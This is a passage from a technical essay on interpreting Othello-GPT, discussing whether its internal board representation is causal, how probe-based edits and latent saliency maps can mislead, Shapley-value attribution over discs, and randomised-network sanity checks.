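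These floors are a practical version of the condition that a world model must be learned. The definition excludes every simple function of the moves, but Garg tried only a few descriptions. A better one could raise the floor, though it would have to close a gap of 18 percentage points to explain the mine/theirs probe. Garg does not test whether the network uses what the probe reads.

### Does the prediction follow an edited board?

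Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 natural boards, which can arise in legal play, and 1,000 unnatural ones, which can't. For each board, they edited the network's activations to flip one disc. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's $N$ most probable next moves, counting the illegal moves on the network's list and the legal moves missing from it.

For example, in the position after C5, turning D4 white changes White's legal moves from C4, C6 and E6 to B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. A network unaffected by the edit would still rank C4, C6 and E6 highest, and two other squares would complete its list of five. C4 would be wrong, and possibly one or both of the other two squares. Each wrong move also means a legal move is missing from the list, so the count would be between 2 and 6.

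Without an edit, the average number of errors was 2.68 for natural boards and 2.59 for unnatural ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Since errors always come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means at most 6% of the natural-board cases had any errors.

The unnatural boards are more informative than the natural ones, because a network that had only memorised which moves follow which positions would have no stored moves for a board that never occurs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing a causal world model on activations that no real input produces.

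Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with their one-vector edit. Flipping a disc reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found a direction for "this disc has just flipped". Subtracting that direction for one such disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network's predictions also respond to a record of recent changes.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* later tested more demanding edits, using a probe that replaces the linear probe's 192 separate directions with one vector per square, one vector per state, and a shared map that combines them. This probe also reads the board with 99% accuracy but needs only 57.5% as many parameters. Its simplicity makes it less likely that the probe does the modelling itself. Edits based on it brought the errors close to zero, even when several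 squares were changed at once. However, the researchers tried every combination of ten edit strengths on each test case, so the result mainly shows that a suitable strength exists.

*MetaOthello* tests whether a probe still works under different rules. The researchers trained each network on two games, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which only the two outermost of the outflanked discs flip. They then edited the board in one game with a probe trained on the other. These edits changed the network's predictions nearly as well as edits made with the game's own probe, so the effect is less likely to depend on some accident of one set of training games.

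Edits with swapped probes worked even for a variant that deletes outflanked discs instead of flipping them, although the swapped probes' directions were only moderately similar to the matching ones (a cosine similarity of about 0.67). Quite different directions can therefore have nearly the same effect, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the network uses that direction.

All these benchmarks also test only whether the right moves rank highest, while a latent saliency map shows how much the probability of one move falls. The results therefore give good reason to believe that D4 matters to C4 when D4's score is high, but weaker support for the exact score.

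### A bag of heuristics

The best-known doubt is the title of a 2024 post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, one early-layer neuron they describe marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. A correct rule would also depend on the colours of the discs. If A4 outflanked discs in another direction, D4 may well belong to the player to move, and the neuron's rule then gives the wrong answer unless other neurons correct it.

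Whether heuristics are a problem for the map depends on where the model uses them. If the model uses one to compute the board from the moves, it may get a square wrong, but the map still correctly describes a prediction based on that mistaken board.

Heuristics that turn the board into moves are compatible with a world model, so "bag of heuristics" and "world model" can both describe the same network. For example, a neuron that responds when C4 is empty, D4 is black and E4 is white implements part of Othello's rule for legal moves, because that rule is a long list of such patterns, any one of which makes a move legal. Lin and colleagues found neurons of this kind in the middle and later layers.

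The damaging case is a heuristic that predicts from the moves without using the board. Editing the board doesn't affect this heuristic, so the map can't include its contribution to the prediction.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* measures how much of the network works by rules about squares. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activation from the state of every square, the latest move, and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but did much worse when they removed the neurons.

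A finer test took each of the 60 playable squares and two patterns that make it legal, for example a diagonal and a row. The researchers switched off the neurons that belonged to one pattern. They then compared positions where only this pattern applied with positions where only the other one did. Leaving out the 12 squares next to the centre, where the separation was less clear, they found:

| Effect on the legal move | Pattern whose neurons were off | Other pattern |
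|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where less than 10% of the probability remained | 34% | 8% |
| Cases where less than 1% remained | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter for the patterns their trees describe. But in about two thirds of the cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so something else also supports it. The researchers say they are missing other mechanisms. These could be more neurons that use the board or heuristics that don't, and the experiment can't show which.

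### Moves before the board

Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network can predict moves without using the board. At each layer, they decoded the board with their probes and the next moves with the network's own output matrix, and noted the first layer at which each was completely correct. If the network derives the moves from the board, the board should be correct no later than the moves.

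From about move 30 on, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when the researchers required only 90% of the squares, or only those that make the legal moves legal. These tests may be fairer, since finding the legal moves doesn't require all 64 squares.

Late in the game, few squares are empty, and each is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network could then use a simpler test, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by discs of a certain kind. Such a test might still use parts of the board but would not need all of it.

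Their interventions are evidence that the model doesn't bypass the board entirely. In 1,000 positions after move 30, edits reduced the average error from 1.99 to 0.11, so the predictions still followed the edited board. Early layers may make a quick guess that later layers correct using the board, or several mechanisms may run side by side. Either way, the board matters in the endgame, but a map at move 55 may leave out more of the computation than a map at move 15.

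### Two transcripts, one board

Causal completeness has a consequence that one can test without any probe. If the output depends on the moves only through the board and the player to move, two transcripts that lead to the same situation must produce the same prediction. This pair does:

- E3, F5, C6, C5, D6
- E3, F5, D6, C5, C6

Black's second and third moves are swapped between the two games. In both, Black ends up with C6, D4, D5, D6, E3 and E4, White has C5, E5 and F5, and it is White's turn.

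Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). According to Cao and colleagues, the paper found that the championship model does not treat the same board as the same state. It predicts a move after one opening and rejects that move after another opening that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves made most of the resulting games invalid. The synthetic model did not have these problems.

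The first finding may partly reflect good prediction. The championship model learned to predict experts' moves, and the order of the opening moves may be evidence about the players, such as which lines they have studied. A good predictor could then make different predictions for the same board. The finding still rules out causal completeness, because the prediction depends on something that is not on the board.

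The effect of the replaced moves is harder to explain away, because the rules don't change when a player makes a strange move. The championship model seems to track the board well only in the kinds of games that experts play. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call this a *local* world model, meaning one that holds for some states of the world and not for others.

The widely spread scores in the championship model's published maps may therefore come from an unreliable internal board or the order of the moves, as well as from strategy. Comparing maps for transcripts that lead to the same board would help test this, because strategy that depends only on the board should produce the same map each time.

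### When an edit works for the wrong reason

A probe direction can also contain parts that the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B that reads out whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer, "True" or "False", was to each one.

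The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading much more than removing the shared ones did.

This doesn't contradict the Othello benchmarks, because Tiwari and colleagues start from a direction that, as a whole, is known to affect behaviour, and ask which parts of it cause the effect. But it does suggest how a latent saliency map could go wrong. Suppose the direction for "D4 is mine" consists largely of parts that the later layers ignore. An edit could then change the probe's reading of D4 while hardly affecting what the network uses, and D4 would get too low a score. The probe's new reading is therefore not enough to confirm that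 an edit succeeded.

An edit can also wrongly suggest that the model uses what a probe reads. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that an edit can act through a pathway that is inactive in normal operation. Suppose one number $u$ in the activation is 1 when D4 is black and −1 when it is white, but later layers ignore it. Another number $v$ is always 0 in real games, but later layers would respond if it changed. A probe that reads $u + v$ is perfectly accurate, because $v$ adds nothing. An edit along the probe's direction changes $u$ and $v$ by the same amount, and the change in $v$ alters the prediction, even though the prediction depends on neither number in real games.

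The Othello results are unlikely to be entirely of this kind, because the inactive pathway would have to produce the correct legal moves for flipped and erased discs all over the board, for several changes at once, and for boards that can't occur. The work on rule-based neurons provides separate evidence, because it involved switching off neurons in ordinary positions, not editing along a probe direction. But both arguments concern averages, so a particular score in a particular map could still be partly due to an unusual activation.

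### Reading a map of partial use

For the synthetic model, the evidence supports a learned, emergent and causal world model, but not a complete one. A map of board squares therefore explains part of the computation, and nobody has measured how much. The intervention benchmarks can't measure this, because a strong edit can override a shortcut that matters a great deal in normal operation.

Suppose the network predicts a move when its score $\ell$ is positive, and computes

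$$\ell = b + 2s.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the board makes the move legal and −1 if it doesn't, and $s$ is a shortcut that goes straight from the transcript to the prediction. With $b = s = 1$, the score is 3, two thirds of which comes from the shortcut. Changing $b$ to −1 lowers the score to 1, so the network still predicts the move. Changing $b$ to −5 lowers it to −3, and the network no longer predicts the move. The benchmark would count the second edit as a success, although the board contributed only a third of the original score.

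The example suggests choosing the strength of an edit carefully. An edit to a map should produce an activation that resembles those from real positions in which the square has the new colour. To check this, a researcher can compare the probe's reading after the edit with its usual range in such positions. This check is only partial, because the reading can fall within that range even when other parts of the activation are abnormal.

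Variables that don't appear on the board can also affect the model's predictions. The mixed networks in *MetaOthello* have to infer whether a game is ordinary Othello or a variant, and many openings are legal in both. The researchers found a small circuit in the middle layers that determines which game the network infers. They measured ordinary Othello's share of the probability given to moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Steering the circuit in one direction raised that share from 48% to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%. In a related experiment, adding a single vector at layer 5 made the network follow the variant's rules more closely while the decoded board hardly changed. A researcher who suspects such a variable has to decode and score it separately, because a map of squares doesn't include it.

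A high score is also stronger evidence than a low one. If an edit of realistic size removes most of a move's probability and raises the probability of moves that are legal on the edited board, the prediction very likely depended on that square. A score near zero is more ambiguous, because the disc may be irrelevant to the move or a shortcut may have kept the probability up after the edit. For legality in Othello, we can often use the rules to tell which. If flipping the disc would make the move illegal and the score is still near zero, either the edit failed or the model was relying on something other than that square.

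## What is missed when one square is changed at a time?

A score near zero can also result from the rules of Othello. A move is legal if it outflanks discs along at least one of the eight straight lines from its square, so when two lines qualify, breaking one leaves the move legal. The rule is an AND within a line, because there must be opposing discs next to the new disc and a disc of the mover's colour behind them, but an OR between lines. Changing one square at a time reveals the AND but misses the OR. Li and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix on their latent saliency maps and leave it to future research.

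### Two reasons for one move

Suppose White answers C5 with C4, which flips D4. It is now Black's turn:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | *open to Black* | | |
| **C** | *open to Black* | White | Black |
| **D** | *open to Black* | White | Black |
| **E** | *open to Black* | White | Black |
| **F** | *open to Black* | | |

Playing C3 outflanks C4 along the row, with C5 at the other end, and D4 along the diagonal, with E5 at the other end. Flipping any one of these four discs breaks one line and leaves the other intact. A legality score, which is 1 if the flip makes C3 illegal and 0 otherwise, therefore gives 0 to every disc on the board. These scores correctly show that no single disc is necessary for C3 to be legal, but they don't explain why it is legal.

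Some scores based on probability are nonzero, but they are misleading. Black has five legal moves, so an ideal model gives C3 a probability of 1/5. If D4 turns black, D3 becomes illegal but B4 and F4 become legal, so Black has six moves and the probability of C3 falls to 1/6. D4 gets a score of 0.033 even though C3 is still legal.

D5 has a much stronger effect. It lies on neither line, but turning it white leaves Black only two legal moves, C3 and E3, so the probability of C3 rises to 1/2 and D5 scores −0.3. Someone reading the map would think D5 was the main obstacle to C3, though it has nothing to do with that move. *Explain Your Move* (2019) describes a similar fault in chess, where maps based on the change in a position's value, or in the probabilities of all moves together, highlight pieces irrelevant to the move played.

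One could instead score the ratio between the probabilities of C3 and E3. E3 stays legal after each of the six possible flips, so the ratio never changes for the ideal model. This removes the false signals but leaves the map blank again.

### Breaking a line and restoring it

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without one of the rocks, so neither throw seems to have made a difference. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that experiments on neural networks systematically miss causes of this kind when they change one component at a time.

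*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing the direction of the test to suit how the parts combine. Breaking one part of a working computation finds all the inputs of an AND, while restoring one part of a broken computation finds all the inputs of an OR. Mueller suggests doing both.

Testing one disc at a time fails for C3 in both directions. If we change one disc to the wrong colour, C3 stays legal because the other line is enough to make it legal. If we start with all four discs in the wrong colour and restore only one, C3 stays illegal because each line needs two correct discs. We would have to break one line first and then test the discs of the other.

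All this assumes that the network combines the lines as a strict OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also describes ADDER gates, whose inputs add up. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. If Othello-GPT's logit for C3 were higher with two lines than with one, breaking one line would lower it, and the map would show the drop.

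Some evidence suggests that the network does compute the OR. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* counts 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The post identifies 610 neurons that each detect almost perfectly whether at least one pattern from a group is present, where every pattern in the group makes the same move legal. Such a neuron can stay active when one of two lines that make the move legal is broken.

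Many pattern neurons in the last layer also suppress the move they detect. Switching them off raised that move's probability by 15% on average. The post's tentative explanation is that these neurons help even out the probabilities of the legal moves. If so, they would also hide some of the extra support from a second line.

The result also depends on which output is measured. In an example from *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, switching off the neurons for one pattern lowered the logit of the legal move D1 from 8.56 to 4.05. A score based on rank would not have shown this large drop, because D1 still ranked above the illegal moves, which had logits of about 2.19.

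The network could also be redundant in a different way, by storing each disc twice, so that an edit might change only one copy. The same paper tested this by removing the directions that a linear probe uses at layer 5 and training a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than random guessing. A second linear copy at that layer is therefore unlikely, but there could still be copies in another form or at earlier moves.

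### Shapley values for discs

The Shapley value avoids the blank map by testing each disc in many different situations. Start with every disc flipped and restore the real colours one disc at a time, in random order. A disc's Shapley value is the average change in the output when its turn comes:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_\pi \cup \{j\}) - v(P_\pi)\Big).$$

The sum runs over all orders $\pi$ of the $n$ discs, and $P_\pi$ is the set of discs that come before $j$ in $\pi$. $v(S)$ is the output when the discs in $S$ have their real colours and all others are flipped. This is the value SHAP uses, with discs as the features and the opposite colour as the baseline.

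For the legality of C3, $v(S)$ is 1 if $S$ contains both C4 and C5 or both D4 and E5, and 0 otherwise. D5 and E4 make no difference, so only the order of the other four discs matters. There are 24 such orders, and C4 is the disc that makes C3 legal in six of them:

- C5 comes first and C4 second (two orders).
- C4 comes third, after C5 and one disc of the diagonal (four orders).

C4 therefore gets 6/24 = 1/4, and by symmetry so do C5, D4 and E5.

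The same procedure works for the probability of C3, but it needs the number of legal moves on all 64 colourings of the six discs. For an ideal model, this gives:

| Disc | Legality: one flip | Legality: Shapley | Probability: one flip | Probability: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.054 |
| C5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| D4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.033 | 0.072 |
| E5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.033 | 0.077 |
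| D5 | 0 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.064 |
| E4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |

The four discs that make C3 legal now have the highest scores, and the last column adds up to 1/5, the probability of C3. D5 still gets a substantial negative score because, even with averaging over colourings, more probability for one legal move leaves less for the others.

Shapley values also don't show which discs belong together. For that we can compare the joint effect of two discs $i$ and $j$ with their separate effects:

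$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

This is positive if the two discs have a larger effect together than their separate effects added up, and negative if one makes the other redundant. The Shapley interaction index averages it over the sets $S$ of other discs, giving each size of set the same total weight. For the legality of C3, two discs on the same line get 2/3 because the line requires both (AND), and two discs on different lines get −1/3 because either line is enough (OR).

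### What is the disc compared with?

All these scores depend on what a square is changed to. Hazineh and colleagues name as a limitation that their map uses only flips, which can hide part of a line. Suppose Black now plays C3, flipping C4 and D4. White can answer with B4, which outflanks both discs between B4 and E4. Flipping C4 or E4 makes B4 illegal, but flipping D4 doesn't, because D4 then closes the line and B4 still outflanks C4. Li and colleagues report the same pattern in their maps, where only the first of several discs flipped in a line appears to contribute.

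Erasing D4 would break the line, so a map based on erasing would mark all three discs. But D4 is a centre square, which is never empty in a real game. A probe trained on real games has no examples of "D4 is empty", so there is little reason to trust its direction for that state. Erasing is a reasonable alternative for the 60 squares outside the centre. But it doesn't solve the problem of the OR, because after C5 and C4, C3 stays legal whichever single disc we erase.

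It also matters whether the altered board could arise in play. C4 isn't a possible opening, so a board with discs on C4, C5 and the centre can only come from C5 followed by C4. Of the 64 colourings of these six discs, only one occurs in a real game. Flipping one disc at a time produces six of the 63 impossible colourings, and the Shapley values use all 63. Allowing only boards from real games would leave just the original board here, with nothing to compare it to.

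The network responded correctly to single flips that led to impossible boards, but this doesn't show that it would respond as well when half the discs have the wrong colour.

### Does an edit stay on its square?

Editing one square can disturb others. Li and colleagues tried a penalty to prevent this, but it didn't clearly help. When they started the edits at layer 5 without the penalty, the predicted moves had 0.22 errors on average. Of the nine penalty weights they tried, only 0.3 lowered the average, to 0.19. The neighbouring weights of 0.2 and 0.4 raised it to 0.77 and 0.51, so the improvement may well be due to chance. These averages also count only errors in the predicted moves, so they can't show whether the penalty kept the other squares unchanged.

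*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* suggests which squares an edit is likely to disturb. Its probe has one vector $r_s$ for each square $s$. When an edit recolours $s$, the probe's scores for another square $s'$ change in proportion to $r_s \cdot r_{s'}$. The 64 vectors have only 52 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. Squares close together on the same row, column or diagonal tend to have similar vectors. Editing D4 should therefore mostly affect nearby squares, which are often on the same lines as D4.

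The low error rates suggest that these side effects rarely change which moves rank highest, but they could still distort the size of a score.

For linear probes, one could choose an edit that leaves the readings of all other squares unchanged. Each square's probabilities depend on two differences between its three scores, so keeping the other 63 squares fixed imposes 126 conditions on a vector of 512 numbers. This usually leaves enough freedom to recolour the target square. However, the edit could still change information in the activation that the probes don't read.

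### The cost of testing combinations

The simplest remedy is to flip two discs at a time. C3 becomes illegal exactly when the pair includes one disc from each line, so testing every pair reveals the full rule. A board with 60 discs has 1,770 pairs, which is manageable for Othello-GPT. But a move that is legal along three lines requires testing all 34,220 triples, and one that is legal along all eight would require testing about 2.6 billion sets of eight.

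Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. If we flip C4 and leave it flipped, D4 and E5 each become necessary, and a second round of single flips finds them. This adds only one run per disc, but we have to choose which disc to flip first, and we can't tell which from a blank map. Trying every disc first amounts to testing all the pairs.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every colouring of the discs, which for 30 discs means about 1.1 billion boards. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of language models on financial text, names this exponential growth as a notable limitation. Sampling random orders takes far fewer runs. With 30 discs, 1,000 orders take about 30,000 edited runs and give a standard error of about 0.014 for a disc with a legality score of 1/4. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) uses approximate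 Shapley values to score attention heads, so they are practical for at least some internal parts of a language model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) also studies approximation, including for interactions between variables.

For Othello-GPT, unreliable edits are probably a bigger obstacle than the number of runs. Shapley sampling flips half of a board's discs on average. The experiments with tensor product probes tried ten edit strengths per square in each test case, which gives 100 combinations for two squares and $10^{15}$ for fifteen. Shapley sampling would need edit strengths that work without such a search.

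Another remedy doesn't require editing the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* turns each neuron's decision tree into a logical rule, an OR of several ANDs. If the network has neurons for both lines of C3, their rules could list "C4 is yours and C5 is mine" and "D4 is yours and E5 is mine" as two reasons, although neither is necessary. Researchers only need to fit the trees once to use them for any position.

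The trees have a depth of four, so each AND can contain at most four conditions. A line with $m$ outflanked discs needs $m + 2$ conditions, because the target square must be empty, the $m$ discs must belong to the opponent, and the disc at the end must belong to the mover. A single path therefore can't represent a line with three or more outflanked discs. Each tree also describes only one neuron, so the trees miss rules that several neurons implement together.

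### Moves and words have the same problem

Input-level maps also miss redundant causes. In the transcript "C5, C4", C5 supplies the disc that completes the row for C3. If we replace C5 with D6, White can still answer with C4, and Black can still play C3 because the diagonal remains. Black again has five legal moves, so the ideal probability of C3 is still 1/5 and C5 scores 0. D6 is the only replacement we can use here, because C4 is illegal after the other two openings.

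If a film review calls the plot both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word alone may not change a classifier's prediction. Shapley values can divide the credit between words, as they do between discs. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes this use, in which each word is a player in a game. The number of combinations again grows exponentially, here with the number of words, and many of the resulting texts are unlike anything a person would write.

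Side effects are a different problem for inputs. Replacing a word changes only that word, so there is no need to check whether the edit reached its target or altered its neighbours. But replacing one move in an Othello transcript can change many squares on the board. For example, replacing C5 with D6 empties C5 and fills D6, so even a non-zero score wouldn't show which of the two changes caused it.

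## Would a map over board squares pass the same randomisation tests?

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would randomise a network's weights and recompute an attribution over decoded world variables. The closest experiment is in *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which randomised image classifiers and recomputed saliency maps at hidden layers instead of at the pixels. In a deletion test, the maps from a random network still did slightly better than noise, so the architecture alone contributed something. But those maps score locations in a hidden layer, without a probe that decodes anything about the world.

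A latent saliency map depends on both a trained network and a trained probe. The conclusions we can draw from the weight test depend heavily on whether we retrain the probe after randomising the network.

### Random weights with the old probe

Suppose we replace all of Othello-GPT's weights with random numbers but keep the old probe. The probe's direction for "D4 is mine" now has no particular relation to anything the network computes. An edit along that direction still changes the output a little, but for reasons unrelated to D4. The map should therefore change almost completely, and the method would pass the test. Passing shows little, because any method that relies on directions fitted to the old weights would pass too.

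Even this easy test should leave out the empty squares. After 16 moves, a board has 20 discs and 44 empty squares, and the method scores only the discs. If we count the empty squares as zeros and ignore signs, two unrelated maps have a rank correlation of about 0.95 because they share those zeros, as happens with the black pixels in MNIST images.

The colours of the discs can also get into the map without any help from the weights. Let $d_s$ be the vector that turns square $s$ from *mine* to *yours*, and let $c_s$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. For a small linear edit, the score is

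$$S_s \approx -\,c_s\, d_s \cdot g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the predicted move's probability. If the entries of $g$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the scores of two squares are related by

$$\mathbb{E}[S_s S_{s'}] = \sigma^2\, c_s c_{s'}\,(d_s \cdot d_{s'}).$$

The tensor product probes suggest that nearby squares on the same line tend to have similar vectors. Neighbouring discs of the same colour would then often get similar scores, so the random network's map could show patches that look meaningful. The signed correlation with the original map would still average zero over many random networks, so a researcher should use that average instead of judging one picture.

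### Random weights with a new probe

A fairer test retrains the probe on the random network. Li and colleagues took this step, although they didn't go on to draw a map. These are the percentages of squares that their probes for black, white and empty got wrong:

| Network | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Linear | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| Synthetic | Linear | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
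| Random | Two matrices | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Synthetic | Two matrices | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. (A footnote in the paper gives the error rate as 47%, but that is the share of empty squares, and therefore the accuracy.) Probes on a random network do much better. Li and colleagues say this is unsurprising because a random network preserves some information about the moves.

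It is possible to be more specific. A random network gives each token $y$ its own random vector $e_y$ and each position $i$ a vector $q_i$. If random attention spreads its weight almost evenly, it adds something like this to the activation at the latest move $T$:

$$h \approx A\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(e_{y_i} + q_i\big),$$

where $A$ is a fixed random matrix. Sixty random vectors in 512 dimensions are practically always linearly independent, so some direction responds to the token C5 and ignores the other 59. A linear probe can use it to tell whether anyone has played C5, and therefore whether the square is occupied. But the sum is the same in whatever order the moves came. It doesn't show who placed a disc, let alone which discs have flipped since. The network's nonlinear layers keep some information about the order, but apparently not much.

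The probe on the random network may have learned little more than which squares hold discs. Its error rates are close to the 26.5% of a probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colours, although Li and colleagues report only the overall error, so a different mixture of mistakes is possible. A map made by flipping discs depends on their colours, which the probe may not have learned.

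The random network's probe even has some of the geometry of a board. When Li and colleagues plotted one vector per square and connected neighbouring squares, they got a somewhat jumbled grid, so a board-like picture is not enough to show that a network has learned the board.

The gradient edit could still make such a probe classify D4 as white, because the edit only needs a direction that separates the probe's outputs for black and white. A probe has such a direction even if it learned it from accidental patterns in its training games. A map based on that probe would then describe how a random network responds to arbitrary edits.

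Erasing a disc is different, since the random network does carry information about occupancy. For a square outside the centre, such as C5, the direction for "C5 is empty" means "the token C5 is not in the transcript". The score for erasing that disc would be roughly an input-level occlusion score for the token, drawn on the board. It could describe the random network correctly without describing a world state that the network had worked out.

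There is no reason to expect either kind of map to follow the lines of discs that make a move legal. Both are unlikely to closely resemble the synthetic model's maps, so the method would probably pass this version of the weight test too.

Much more flexible probes could change that. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) studies alignment maps, which translate between a network's activations and the variables of a proposed algorithm. With nonlinear maps, more than 80% of interventions on randomly initialised networks had the effect the algorithm predicted. A random network is less likely to pass with Li and colleagues' probes, because they are trained only to read the board, whereas alignment maps are usually trained to make the interventions succeed. The result is still a good reason to prefer the linear probes for *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, and to repeat the random-network control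 with those labels.

### Other methods on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, and proposes a test. Apply the method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised ones, compute the same measure of success $T$ each time, and calculate

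$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048.

Probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones at any of them. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's embedding already contains a lot of information about its part of speech.

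In another experiment in the paper, closer to a world state, the researchers decoded the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. By the final layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison isolates what the trained layers add. Keeping the trained embeddings would also be useful for Othello-GPT, whose move embeddings may have acquired some board geometry.

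Results for sparse autoencoder features depend heavily on the measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies. Another language model described each feature and used the description to judge where in a text the feature was active. The scores for these judgements were often similar for trained and random networks. They fell to about chance only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

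So a consistent random vector for each word seems to be enough to produce features that are easy to describe. But features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders have found something a trained network learned.

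The gap between trained and random networks was much clearer for board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the discs on the board from an autoencoder's features at layer 6 of the synthetic Othello-GPT. The best score was 0.95 out of 1 for the trained network and 0.08 for a random one. For chess, the scores were 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one.

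Heap and colleagues suggest that the data explain the contrast, because concepts in language are often rare and tied to particular words, while useful concepts in a board game need not be. The measures also differ. Karvonen and colleagues compared the features with the actual board and used only those that identified a disc of a given colour with at least 95% precision, so a feature that merely shows that C5 is occupied would not count. This is encouraging for a latent saliency map, because its variables also have known correct values.

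One can also randomise the explanation instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to random, and trained only the rest. On a test of editing facts in a language model, these versions scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. A similar test for Othello would replace each probe direction with a random vector of the same length. If edits using these vectors gave a similar map, the map would not depend on what the probe had found.

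### Changing the training data

Li and colleagues came closest to a label test when they visually compared the synthetic and championship models, but they did not permute any labels for that comparison. The championship model also had far less training data. Training another model on the same number of random games, about 112,000, would help separate the effect of expert strategy from the effect of less data.

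A real label test is less obvious for a network that predicts moves. Renaming the 60 squares with one fixed permutation wouldn't work, because the tokens are only index numbers. The training problem would stay the same, and the correct map would be the old one with the squares renamed.

A better way is to keep the transcripts as inputs but replace every target with a move from the same stage of another game chosen at random. The transcript then contains no information about the target beyond the move number, so on new games the best possible prediction ignores the board and a correct map is blank. Changing the rules, as *MetaOthello* does, would be even more informative where the new rules make different discs necessary for the same move, because we can then work out in advance how the map should change.

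### A map drawn from the rules alone

Li and colleagues don't discuss a counterpart of the edge detector for their own maps, but it is easy to construct. A short program can replay the transcript to get the board $B$ and score each disc $s$ from the rules, as in the example of C4 after the opening C5:

$$R_s = P(m \mid B) - P(m \mid B_s)$$

Here $P$ gives every legal move the same probability, $m$ is the move being explained, and $B_s$ is the board with disc $s$ flipped. Like the synthetic model's published maps, the program highlights the discs that make the move legal, but it does so without using the model.

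This program would fail both randomisation tests completely. Its output stays the same whatever happens to the weights or the training data.

Agreement with the rules is therefore weak evidence that a map describes the network. It is some evidence, because random edits would be unlikely to change a network's predictions in the way the rules require, but the intervention benchmark already tests whether edits do this. Li and colleagues also picked the starting layer that gave the fewest errors on that benchmark, and the experiments with tensor product probes searched over edit strengths. Choosing edits that make the predictions follow the rules also makes the map more likely to follow them, even where a shortcut contributes to the original prediction.

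The argument comes down to a ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the map describes the network})}{\Pr(\text{agreement} \mid \text{the map only follows the rules})}.$$

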